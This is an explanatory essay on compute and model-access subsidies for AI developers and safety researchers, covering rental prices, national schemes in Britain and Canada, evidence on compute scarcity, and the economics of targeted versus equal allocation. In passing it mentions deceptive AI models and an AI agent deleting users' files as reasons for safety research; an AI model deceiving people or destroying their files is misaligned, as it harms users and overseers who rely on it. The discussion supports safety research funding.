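# Compute and model-access subsidies for AI developers and safety researchers: targeted or broad?

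## What are compute and access subsidies, and who provides them?

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. A compute subsidy supplies it free or below its market price. An access subsidy gives someone free, discounted or early use of an AI model that its owner controls. Governments, charities and AI companies provide these subsidies to start-ups, larger developers, university scientists and AI safety researchers. No provider can meet all the demand for free compute or model access, so each must decide who gets help. A broad subsidy goes to everyone in a wide class, while a targeted one goes only to recipients the provider chooses on grounds such as need, merit or purpose.

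### What the money buys

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video-game graphics that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counts as compute both the chips and the software, servers, cabling and cooling around them. For accounting purposes, compute is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a hundred chips running for ten hours use 1,000 GPU-hours. The unit is now standard enough that S&P Global Energy, which publishes benchmark prices for power and natural gas, began publishing a daily price for it in late 2026.

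People who don't own chips rent them from cloud providers, companies that sell remote use of their computers. The price depends a good deal on the terms. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, one provider, lists the same chip in its *AI Cloud pricing* at $4.50 on demand, and from $0.79 for a machine that Nebius may take back when it needs the capacity.

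The compute that projects use varies by a factor of about ten thousand. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a small language model to flag unsafe prompts, using 109 GPU-hours on rented cards at a total cost of $88.60. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data for language models, took about 51,000 GPU-hours, a third of them on preliminary work and failed jobs. At the October 2026 H100 rate of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $140,000, though the project used a different Nvidia chip. Building a complete model takes far more compute. Olmo 3, an open language model, occupied 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or roughly 1.376 million GPU-hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a rate of $2 an hour. At the October 2026 rate, it would be nearly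 $3.8 million.

Academic papers mostly report modest equipment. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs and 12% used nine or more. These counts don't show how long the GPUs ran, and only about half of that year's papers reported enough to tell.

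Someone who wants to study a model that its owner keeps on its own servers needs paid access to the model rather than GPU-hours. A program sends text to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the owner charges for each token, a fragment of a word, of input and output. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated biological data, reports both kinds of cost. Sixty tasks cost $248.17 on Anthropic's Opus 5 and $15.35 on its smaller Haiku 4.5. Running sixty tasks on each of five freely downloadable models took 17.6 GPU-hours in total, worth $44.

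For some projects, model access is nearly the whole expense. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which studies systems that look up documents before they answer, cost about $5,600, roughly 90% of it for model access. Other projects need both compute and model access. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which studies honesty in AI bargaining, took about 3,000 GPU-hours of training and about $2,000 of commercial model use. A grant of GPU time alone would not have covered the commercial model use.

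### The forms of help

The oldest form of subsidy is time on a public machine. A government buys a supercomputer and allots hours on it, but gives recipients no cash. Britain does this with its AI Research Resource, whose Gateway route offers first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to the OECD's entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). A larger British call in 2026 offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. The upper figure is very roughly the compute needed to train the language model Olmo 3. UKRI, the national research funder, stated that no funding came with the hours, so applicants had to find money for salaries elsewhere.

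Credits and vouchers let recipients buy computing from an approved commercial cloud provider at the funder's expense. Britain's *Cloud access call*, which had closed to applicants by late September 2026, offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of credits per project.

Reimbursement requires the recipient to spend first. Canada's scheme, described in *AI Compute Access Fund* by the federal industry department (ISED), repays small and medium-sized firms two-thirds of their eligible costs on Canadian clouds and half on foreign ones. A firm with $300,000 in eligible costs therefore recovers $200,000 if it used a Canadian cloud and $150,000 if it used a foreign one. It can claim only after signing an agreement with the department.

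Tax relief comes later still, through the tax return. Britain, for example, has let companies claim research and development relief on cloud computing costs since 2023.

Free model access usually takes the form of API credits from the company that owns the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra training could confine a model's bad behaviour to a specially marked context, and received such credits from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The project also ran on a public machine and drew on charitable funding. Combining subsidies makes it hard to attribute a result to any one of them, since each funder can fairly report that it supported the work.

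Changes in rental prices affect how much compute a subsidy provides if the funder promises money rather than hours. H100 rents rose 35% over the months from January 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. By the end of that rise, a voucher fixed in dollars in January bought about a quarter less compute, while an award of 10,000 hours on a public machine still provided 10,000 hours. When rents fall, a dollar voucher buys more, but an award of hours stays the same. Contract rents for Nvidia's newer B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

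### Why subsidise at all?

A laboratory that pays for an experiment and publishes the result cannot charge everyone who later uses it. A laboratory that weighs only its own gain will therefore run fewer experiments than would be best for society. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made this argument about research in general around 1960, and advocates of compute subsidies have adopted it.

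For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how discussion of AI in a model's training data affects the model's behaviour, relied on free software and data from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and others. Geodesic Research, the small group that ran the study, then released its own models and datasets. However, the argument depends on release, because compute that goes into a secret product leaves much less for others to use. This may be why open publication and particular licences were the most common conditions that interviewees described for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024).

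Another reason for subsidies is that some small teams cannot raise money. Investors struggle to judge untried ideas, and a half-trained model is poor collateral for a loan. When the Government of Canada (2026) announced awards from its fund, it called the cost of compute "a major barrier to growth" for many small and medium-sized firms. But a high price alone does not justify a subsidy, since other inputs, such as engineers, are also expensive. The argument holds only if some projects would repay their cost but still cannot get funding, and a funder may have trouble telling these apart from projects that investors turned down for good reason.

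Advocates describe safety research as a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid, as with street lighting. A published method for catching a deceptive model would protect the customers of every developer that adopted it, as well as many people who aren't customers of any developer. No developer collects that whole benefit, so the market will probably supply too little of the work. Companies do have selfish reasons to pay for some of it, since few buyers want an AI agent that deletes their files. The case for subsidy therefore looks stronger when the benefit goes to outsiders than when safety helps sell a product. The work is also not always cheap. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000.

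Governments also offer subsidies because they want domestic AI firms and worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. Canada's more generous rate for Canadian clouds makes sense as support for the country's cloud industry, but not as a remedy for unpaid-for knowledge or scarce capital. Davies and Vipra see a possible tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of uses in the public interest. A scheme that pursues both goals will sometimes have to choose between an applicant who serves only the first and one who serves only the second.

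### On what basis do providers choose?

A provider can target its help by need, merit, purpose or trustworthiness. Selecting on need favours people who could not otherwise afford the compute. Need is hard to measure, so providers tend to use the size of the organisation as a proxy. Selecting on merit favours the best proposals, usually as judged by expert reviewers. Selecting on purpose favours particular uses of the compute, such as medical research or AI safety. Selecting on trustworthiness favours recipients the provider can rely on to use the resource safely and keep to the terms, which matters most when the resource is a model that could do harm if misused.

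Excellence and need can favor different applicants. The strongest proposal may come from a group that already has plenty of GPUs, and the neediest applicant may have no track record for a reviewer to judge or a provider to trust. A funder that announces it will support "excellent researchers who lack resources" has not yet decided how to treat applicants who meet only one of those criteria.

Most real schemes select recipients on more than one basis. Britain's *AI open access call*, which offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, was open to researchers and developers in universities, industry, the public sector and elsewhere. But it tied the compute to priority areas that included nuclear fusion, quantum technologies and medical research, so selection depended in large part on a project's purpose.

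Canada's fund also combines broad eligibility with selective awards. Under ISED's *Program Guide*, applicants must be Canadian-registered for-profit companies that develop AI and have eligible compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million. Assessors then weigh market potential, management capability, technology readiness, benefits to Canada and fit with government priorities, according to ISED's *Application Guide*. In May 2026 the government announced 44 projects, which share $66 million of the $300 million fund, an average of $1.5 million each.

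Assessors also consider a firm's financial capacity. This is prudent, since the firm has to pay its cloud bill before it can claim anything back and must bear a third or a half of the cost itself. But the fund's stated aim is to help firms that find compute too expensive, and a company with no money, which fits that aim best, is poorly placed to pass the assessment.

So the number of awards and the grounds for choosing among applicants are a much better guide to how targeted a scheme is than its eligibility rules. Tax relief comes closest to broad provision, because any firm with qualifying costs can claim it and no panel ranks the claims. Modest standing offers fall in between. Britain's Gateway route, for instance, has no closing date, as *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* notes, though every project must take place in the country and aim to benefit it.

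### One laboratory and 10,000 GPU-hours

Economists have terms for the ways a subsidy can miss its target, and one example can introduce them. Suppose a charity wants to help safety researchers who cannot afford compute, and offers a university laboratory 10,000 free GPU-hours, the most that Britain's Gateway route allows. At $2.74 an hour, the offer is worth $27,400. It would pay for about ninety studies the size of Alderete and colleagues', or for half of one model in *Alignment Pretraining*.

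If the laboratory has a rich sponsor and idle GPUs of its own, it is not one the charity meant to help, and the award is an *inclusion error*. An *exclusion error* occurs when a laboratory the charity did mean to help loses out, for example because the form requires a long list of publications. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, because a stricter form stops more rich applicants but also deters more poor ones. Exclusion errors are harder to notice because the charity has no record of laboratories that never applied.

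*Leakage* is the share of the subsidy that reaches people outside the intended group or goes to an unapproved use. Leakage would be 20% if the charity chose the right laboratory but one of the laboratory's members spent 2,000 of the 10,000 hours on a commercial product for a friend's company. If the charity chose the wrong laboratory, all 10,000 hours would leak.

Now suppose instead that every hour goes to safety research, but the laboratory had planned to buy 4,000 GPU-hours itself and cancels the purchase when the award arrives. It uses 10,000 hours instead of 4,000. *Additionality*, the activity that happens only because of the subsidy, is 6,000 hours. *Crowding out*, the fall in the laboratory's own spending, is the price of 4,000 hours, or $10,960. The laboratory might use that money to pay a research assistant for a few months. In that case, the charity has in effect paid for the assistant,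 and if it reports 10,000 hours of new safety research, it overstates the increase by two-thirds. Because the 4,000-hour purchase never took place, an evaluator has to estimate its size, typically from what similar laboratories did without an award.

Finally, *incidence* is how the benefit divides between buyers and sellers once prices have adjusted. The laboratory gets the full benefit of free hours on the charity's own machine. But suppose the charity hands out vouchers worth $27,400 for use on commercial clouds, many other funders do the same, and the providers have few spare chips. If the extra demand raises rents by 10%, the laboratory's voucher buys about 9,100 hours instead of 10,000. About 9% of its value has passed to the cloud provider, and buyers without vouchers also pay the higher rent.

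## Does a shortage of compute hold research back, and whose?

A provider that targets subsidies by need assumes that some researchers would do more or better work with more compute. Unequal access alone doesn't show this. A theorist with no GPUs may have no use for them, while a laboratory with a thousand may be turning down good projects because it needs more.

### How unequal is access?

Companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, found that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, according to separate Epoch AI data on chip ownership. OpenAI, which mostly rents its compute,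 had access to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

University researchers have far less compute than AI companies. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running day and night would take 39 years to supply the 1.376 million GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3. OpenAI could supply the same amount in about 49 minutes if it used all its chips for nothing else.

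Some universities are much better off than this. Harvard's Kempner Institute expected to have 1,144 GPUs by the spring of 2026, according to John (2026), *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*. Its 424 newest large chips could supply Olmo 3's GPU-hours in about four and a half months. The institute's executive director said that most institutions would have to halt all other work for months to run one large project. The University of Texas has set aside more than 1,000 GPUs for its own generative AI researchers, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. So a rule that assumes academics are short of compute would make inclusion errors at places like these.

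The gap in research spending among universities also seems to be widening. In a group of 57 American computing departments that award doctorates, Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely moved. Spending is also lower in states covered by EPSCoR, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme to strengthen research in states where it is less competitive. Among the most research-intensive universities, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in those states and $14.9 million elsewhere. These figures cover all research spending, including salaries, so they are only a rough guide to who has GPUs.

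Shared national machines only partly narrow the gap between universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and about three-quarters of computing time on the NSF's shared systems. These researchers may do more of the work that needs large machines. But Allen and Taufer also point out that competing for resources takes staff and free time, which richer universities can provide, so a professor with a heavy teaching load and no grants office may never apply.

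### What do researchers say they lack?

The best-known evidence against the premise is a survey from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of about 31,000 American AI researchers, mainly from the author lists of leading conferences and journals, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

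When respondents rated the inputs to their most significant recent project, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings are of limited use to a funder, because an input can be essential to someone who already has enough of it. Respondents' spending priorities are more useful. Asked what they would buy first if their project's budget doubled, 52% chose more researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth chose compute, and a similar share chose data.

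In the survey, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute. Yet 43% had never rejected a project for that reason, and respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people. A shortage of compute seems to have shrunk projects more often than it stopped them. This could still be a loss if the smaller experiment could not answer the original question.

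Academics and company researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, although the academics may have used older and slower chips. More academics said their needs had outgrown their access. The clearest divide was by how much compute people already used. Heavy users worried most about not having enough, especially those in academia.

This complicates targeting by need, because the people with the least compute may not be the ones most held back by a lack of it. Gelles and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have chosen fields that need a lot of compute, and would be the quickest to use any new supply. A broad offer could then widen the gap between heavy and light users, a risk that CSET repeated in its summary for policymakers. A funder that wants to reduce inequality would resist this, but one that only wants more research might accept it, provided that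 the heavy users used the extra compute well.

The survey is also old for this field. CSET ran it in the spring and summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Since then, many more researchers have moved to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers about these models rose from 2% of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. A researcher who said in 2022 that talent mattered more than compute may have been working on something that ran on a single GPU. The result is good evidence that compute was not a universal bottleneck then, but fairly weak evidence about who is short of it in 2026.

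### Do papers with more GPUs have more influence?

Another approach is to look at what researchers publish. Chen and colleagues used an AI model to search 13,921 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 for the type and number of GPUs used. They multiplied the number of chips by each chip's theoretical top speed to measure hardware capability, and compared the result with citations and conference awards. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs.

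Hardware was far more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most capable hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of total hardware capability, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. These papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 10% (14.5% against 9.1%), but most highly cited papers came from the other 80%.

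The team then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, allowing for the conference, the number of authors and the number of organisations involved. A paper with ten times the hardware capability ranked about 3.5 places higher out of a hundred in citations. Hardware explained only an additional 0.4 percentage points of the variation in rank. With a ranking that compares papers across a wider field, the difference fell to 1.3 places and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

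Hao and colleagues reached a broadly similar result for foundation models. They identified 5,889 accepted papers at the eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors about their work. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Citations had a modest correlation with the number of GPUs and a stronger one with total processing speed.

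They also looked at rejected papers, which only one of the eight conferences releases. The 613 rejected or withdrawn papers used less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. This comparison is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that greater GPU power makes publication in top venues more likely.

### What would extra GPUs cause?

Neither study shows what would happen if a funder gave a laboratory more GPUs. Laboratories with many GPUs tend to have other advantages, such as famous senior researchers, good engineers and press offices, and these probably attract citations too. Success also brings in money for hardware, which may explain some of the correlation. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the authors' past citations, the institution's standing and whether the code or data had been released, the gain associated with ten times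 the hardware shrank from 3.1 places to 2.7 in the same set of papers. Controls can account only for measured advantages, and Chen and colleagues themselves warn against a causal reading.

Other measurement errors may hide a real effect, since errors of this sort usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The capability measure doesn't include how long the chips ran, so an afternoon's test on eight GPUs counts the same as a three-month training run on the same GPUs. It also misses compute that researchers reach through a company's API. The GPU counts printed in papers can be wrong too. Hao and colleagues could compare the printed count with what the first author told them for 140 papers, and found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, while 15% had used fewer. Some respondents said they had left experiments out.

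A citation ranking is also relative, so if a subsidy doubled everyone's compute and every paper became twice as useful, the average rank would not change.

The largest omission is work that nobody attempted. Suppose a researcher with four GPUs wants to test how a model's early training affects its later behaviour, and each model needs 20,000 GPU-hours, as in the *Alignment Pretraining* study. Training one model would occupy all four GPUs for about seven months. She drops the idea and instead writes a paper that needs two GPUs for a week and is widely cited. In a database of publications, her paper looks like evidence that good work needs little compute, and there is no record of the experiment she gave up. Comparing papers within a topic makes this worse, because the shortage may have affected which topic she chose.

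Still, the loss in such a case is the difference in value between the experiment she gave up and the paper she wrote, and that difference may be small. Allen and Taufer note that academics have often responded to scarcity with ideas that later worked at a large scale. One respondent to the CSET survey deliberately picked projects that compute didn't limit, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. But if nearly everyone outside the large companies avoids the same compute-heavy questions, those questions get little independent study, however good the research done instead.

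The question would be easier to answer with a natural experiment, in which an accident or administrative rule gave some researchers more compute than others who were equally promising. No such study of AI research appears to exist. The closest is *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024), which used the allocation process of XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of supercomputers, to isolate how limits on computing affect scientific output. XSEDE served researchers across the sciences, so an estimate from it would have to be extrapolated to AI. A climate scientist who runs a longer simulation and an AI researcher who trains a larger model may gain very different amounts from an extra thousand hours of computing.

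### Do safety researchers need more compute than others?

How much a shortage of compute holds research back depends on the method. Theoretical work, such as proving that a training procedure has some property, mainly needs money for salaries and perhaps credits for an AI assistant, so GPU-hours would do little for it.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. It requires the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and enough GPUs to hold and run the model. Larger models need more GPUs. A small open model may fit on one, while the largest open models need several machines.

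Evaluation means running a model on tests to see what it can do or how it behaves. When the model belongs to a company, the main cost is API fees, so free GPU-hours are little help.

Training experiments vary the most in how much compute they need. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took more than 180 times as much compute as Alderete and colleagues' whole study of safety filters. If a charity gave every safety researcher the same number of GPU-hours, some would have far more than they could use and others would have too few to train one model.

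Hao and colleagues' data also suggest this, although they did not treat AI safety as a category. Papers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than papers on later training or on running finished models. A paper's subject made less difference. Papers on security, a category that includes privacy and resistance to attack, used somewhat fewer GPUs at the median, but the gap was not statistically significant. Funders can therefore probably judge an applicant's need better from the planned experiment than from the label "safety".

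Some argue that safety work needs unusually large models. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, an experiment on a small model may give false reassurance. This is plausible for questions such as whether a model can recognise that it is being tested, but less so for a flaw in a training method that shows up at every size. Researchers can study such a flaw cheaply on small models, then check the results once on a larger one. A targeted programme could offer small awards for the first stage and a few large ones for the check.

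### Will falling prices remove the need?

Sceptics can reply that the shortage will end on its own. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

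*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fall by anywhere from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies have been selling at a loss. If so, investors are already providing a broad access subsidy, and part of the fall in prices could reverse when they stop. But even a much slower decline would matter to a funder. At 13-fold a year, an experiment that costs $10,000 in model use today would cost about $770 next year.

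The cost also falls fastest at the start. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score drops by 66% in a quarter, so a funder who waits three months could buy the same performance for about a third of the price. Two years later, the cost drops by 32% a quarter. For work that isn't urgent, such as using a model to label a large archive, it may be better to postpone the grant.

Waiting for prices to fall doesn't suit every project. An evaluation of a new model is most useful before the public relies on it, and by the time the same performance is cheap, the developer will probably have released something more capable. The 13-fold figure is also for the cost of using models. GPU rents, which matter more to people who train models, rose in early 2026. Using models can get cheaper even as rents rise, because newer models can reach the same score with much less computation.

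According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The United States once considered spending $2.25 billion on a national AI research resource for academics, which would cover roughly three weeks of Anthropic's current spending.

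So falling prices weaken the case for subsidising work that needs a fixed level of performance, but much less so for work that has to keep up with the newest systems. Subsidies can't close the gap with the leading developers either. To hold a university's compute budget at a constant fraction of Anthropic's, a funder would have to quadruple it every year, and few could do that for long. Funders could more realistically pay for particular experiments that outside groups could not otherwise run. To do that, they would need to ask each applicant what the extra compute would make possible, as well as how many GPUs they already have.

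## When does targeting do better than giving to everyone?

Asking every applicant what extra compute would let them do takes reviewers' time, and reviewers will misjudge some of the answers. A funder can avoid both problems by sharing its compute equally among everyone who applies, but then much of it may go to people who would have managed without it. Economists have studied this choice mainly for cash and food aid to poor households. Their reasoning applies fairly well to compute, but their numbers much less so.

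### One million GPU-hours

Suppose a funder has 1,000,000 GPU-hours to give away and 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom could not run their projects without help. If everyone gets an equal share of 1,000 hours, those 200 receive 200,000 hours in total, and the other 800,000 go to applicants who had alternatives.

Now suppose the funder screens the applicants. Screening uses 20% of the budget, which leaves 800,000 hours. The reviewers admit 160 of the 200 needy applicants and, by mistake, 80 of the others. The 40 needy applicants they reject get nothing. Each of the 240 people admitted gets about 3,333 hours, so the needy get about 533,000 in total, well over twice as many as before.

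If all that counts is the number of hours reaching the needy, screening could use up to 70% of the budget before equal shares did better. That would leave 300,000 hours, and because two-thirds of the people admitted are needy, 200,000 of those hours would go to them, the same as under equal shares. More generally, if the needy make up a share *p* of applicants and a share *s* of those admitted, targeting gets them more hours than equal shares as long as screening uses less than 1 − *p*/*s* of the budget.

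Whether targeting does better therefore depends a good deal on how common need is, and there is little point in screening when nearly everyone is needy. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants are needy, and that the reviewers are as accurate as before, admitting 80% of the needy and 10% of the rest. Screening could then take up to 17.5% of the budget, down from 70%, before the needy got less than they would from equal shares. If it took 20%, the needy would get about 776,000 hours instead of 800,000, and 160 of them would get none.

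When need is rare, though, the reviewers don't have to be very good. In the original example, screening only has to give 60 of the 240 places to needy applicants to break even. A random draw would give them 48 on average.

Counting only the hours that reach needy applicants puts equal shares at a disadvantage, because it gives no credit for useful work by anyone else. Equal shares do better than targeting if an hour used by one of the other 800 applicants is worth more than 62.5% of an hour used by a needy one. A funder that mainly wants to reduce inequality would probably set the value below that level. One that mainly wants good research might set it higher, since a well-equipped laboratory may also have the engineers to make the most of extra hours.

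### How accurate is screening in practice?

Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, measured the trade-off for two national cash programmes, one in Indonesia and one in Peru. Neither government can observe most people's incomes, so officials predict them from things they can easily see or ask about, such as a family's roof, refrigerator and number of rooms. Hanna and Olken fitted each country's prediction formula to half of a large household survey, then compared its predictions with the actual consumption of households in the other half. The formulas used 82 variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, and explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in consumption.

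A more generous cut-off lets in more of the poor and also more of everyone else. To reach 80% of the households it meant to help, a government would also have to give money to between 22% and 31% of the households outside that group, a share Hanna and Olken call the inclusion error. The imaginary compute reviewers also found 80% of the needy but let in only 10% of the others, which is probably optimistic. If they did no better than the governments' formulas, they would let in between 176 and 248 of the other 800 applicants. The needy would then get between about 314,000 and 381,000 hours, much less than the 533,000 they get with the more accurate reviewers but still well above the 200,000 from equal shares. Screening could use about half the budget before the needy got less than they would from equal shares.

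Hanna and Olken then asked which cut-off would do the most good with a fixed budget. They added up a standard measure of each household's welfare, (*y* + *b*)^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where *y* is income per person, *b* is the benefit and ρ sets how strongly the measure favours the poor. They used a ρ of 3, at which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. The best programme was narrow. In Indonesia it covered 19% of the population and missed 58% of the target group, and in Peru it covered 18% and missed 52%. A wider programme would have missed fewer poor households but left less for the very poorest. Values of 1 and 5 for ρ led to similar conclusions.

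This result depends partly on how cheap the screening was. Screening cost 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru, because officials collect simple facts about millions of households every three years. Experts who read technical proposals cost far more per decision. In the compute example, 20% of the budget is 200,000 hours. At the October 2026 rental rate of $2.74 an hour, that is $548,000, or $548 per applicant, enough for perhaps a few hours of an expert's time.

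Anti-poverty programmes assume that help is worth more to people who have less. This is nearly self-evident for food, but CSET's survey suggested it may be false for compute. A compute funder that ranked applicants by how little they owned, as those programmes do, could accurately identify those with the least and still select people who have no use for its compute. It needs to measure the gap between what a worthwhile project requires and what the applicant can get elsewhere, which is harder to observe than a sign of poverty such as a household's roof.

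Screening also treats similar people differently. Hanna and Olken compared each household with others within five percentiles of it in the income distribution. When the inclusion error was around 30% to 40%, these similar households got different outcomes about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. Equal shares avoid this, which may matter a lot to a funder that has to defend its decisions in public. But "fair" has no settled meaning in research computing. According to *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a proposal for allocating time on shared research machines, people use it to mean scientific merit, equal access, returns in proportion to each party's contribution, or fit with national priorities. Equal shares are fair only in the sense of equal access.

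### Choosing by a visible characteristic

A funder can also target without judging applicants one by one. The economist George Akerlof argued for this in a 1978 paper, reissued online as *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). A tag is a characteristic, such as age or employment status, that identifies a group whose members are needy on average. Akerlof compared tagging with a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below some level and taxes those above it, whoever they are. The negative income tax treats people with similar incomes alike and is fairly cheap to run, but a generous payment requires a high tax rate.

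If the average income is $50,000 and the government guarantees everyone $20,000, it needs a flat tax of 40%. If a tag lets it pay the $20,000 to only a fifth of the population, the cost averages $4,000 per person across the whole population, and a tax of 8% is enough. People then keep more of each extra dollar they earn, so they have more reason to work. But poor people without the tag get nothing.

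The obvious tags for compute are career stage, firm size, type of institution and location. A scheme could favour the American states covered by EPSCoR, for example. A clerk can check such a tag in a few minutes, but it can be badly wrong in particular cases. The tag "university laboratory" would include Harvard's Kempner Institute and exclude an independent researcher with no GPUs.

A good tag should also be hard to acquire on purpose. Hanna and Olken cite research from Colombia, where households' reported scores bunched just below the eligibility cut-off as the formula became known. They also mention Britain's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851 and led people to put up dark, badly ventilated buildings. A scheme that reserved free hours for laboratories with fewer than eight GPUs would give a laboratory with seven a reason not to buy another. Few professors would move to another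 state to get GPU time, so location is a safer tag.

Some governments deal with gaming by keeping their formulas secret and changing them every few years. But a household that doesn't know the formula can't tell whether an official has applied it correctly. Similarly, if a compute funder kept its criteria secret, rejected applicants would be unable to show that it had made a mistake.

### Letting applicants sort themselves

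Applicants usually know more about their own needs than any reviewer. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, showed how a programme can use this knowledge by imposing an "ordeal", a requirement that makes help slightly unpleasant to obtain. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of welfare from a transfer and another would gain 10. If qualifying reduces each person's welfare by 11 units, the first still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't. The ordeal is pure waste, but the programme saves the cost of a transfer that would have done little good.

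They also showed that the intended recipient can gain from a restriction that looks harmful to them. In their example, one worker can earn twice the hourly wage of another, and the government pays a transfer to anyone who earns less than a set amount. If the transfer is too generous, the better-paid worker will work less to qualify. With a lower earnings limit, that worker would have to give up more income to qualify, so the government can raise the transfer from 1.25 to 1.575 without the better-paid worker claiming it. The low-wage worker earns less than they would have chosen but is better off overall.

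The form of the help can also help screen out people who don't need it. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a programme that pays $5,000 in cash to people who report low incomes, some of whom are hiding other earnings. If the programme replaces $2,000 of the cash with modest housing that poor recipients would have rented for $2,000 anyway, they lose nothing. People with hidden earnings want better housing, so they gain less from cheating. Compute already works a little like this. Almost anyone would accept $2,740, but 1,000 GPU-hours that the recipient can't resell appeal mainly to people with something to run. A funder could also offer older chips or overnight slots, which would interest a laboratory with no compute much more than one with its own H100s, although some needy projects require newer hardware.

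An experiment that Hanna and Olken ran with colleagues in Indonesia supports the theory. In some places officials enrolled eligible households automatically, and in others people had to apply, which took about three hours. Recipients who had to apply were about 20% poorer than those enrolled automatically. Better-off households mostly guessed correctly that they would fail the eligibility test, so they didn't apply.

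A long research proposal may not sort people in the same way. It will usefully deter people who have only a vague idea of what to do with the compute hours. But richer universities can more easily spare the staff and time to write one, so it may favor applicants who need the subsidy less. Hanna and Olken similarly warn that complicated forms can put off applicants who read poorly or aren't used to dealing with officials.

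Proposals also take applicants time, which doesn't appear in a funder's accounts. If each of the 1,000 applicants in the example spends 20 hours on a form and their time is worth $50 an hour, they use $1 million worth of time competing for $2.74 million of compute, and 760 of them receive none.

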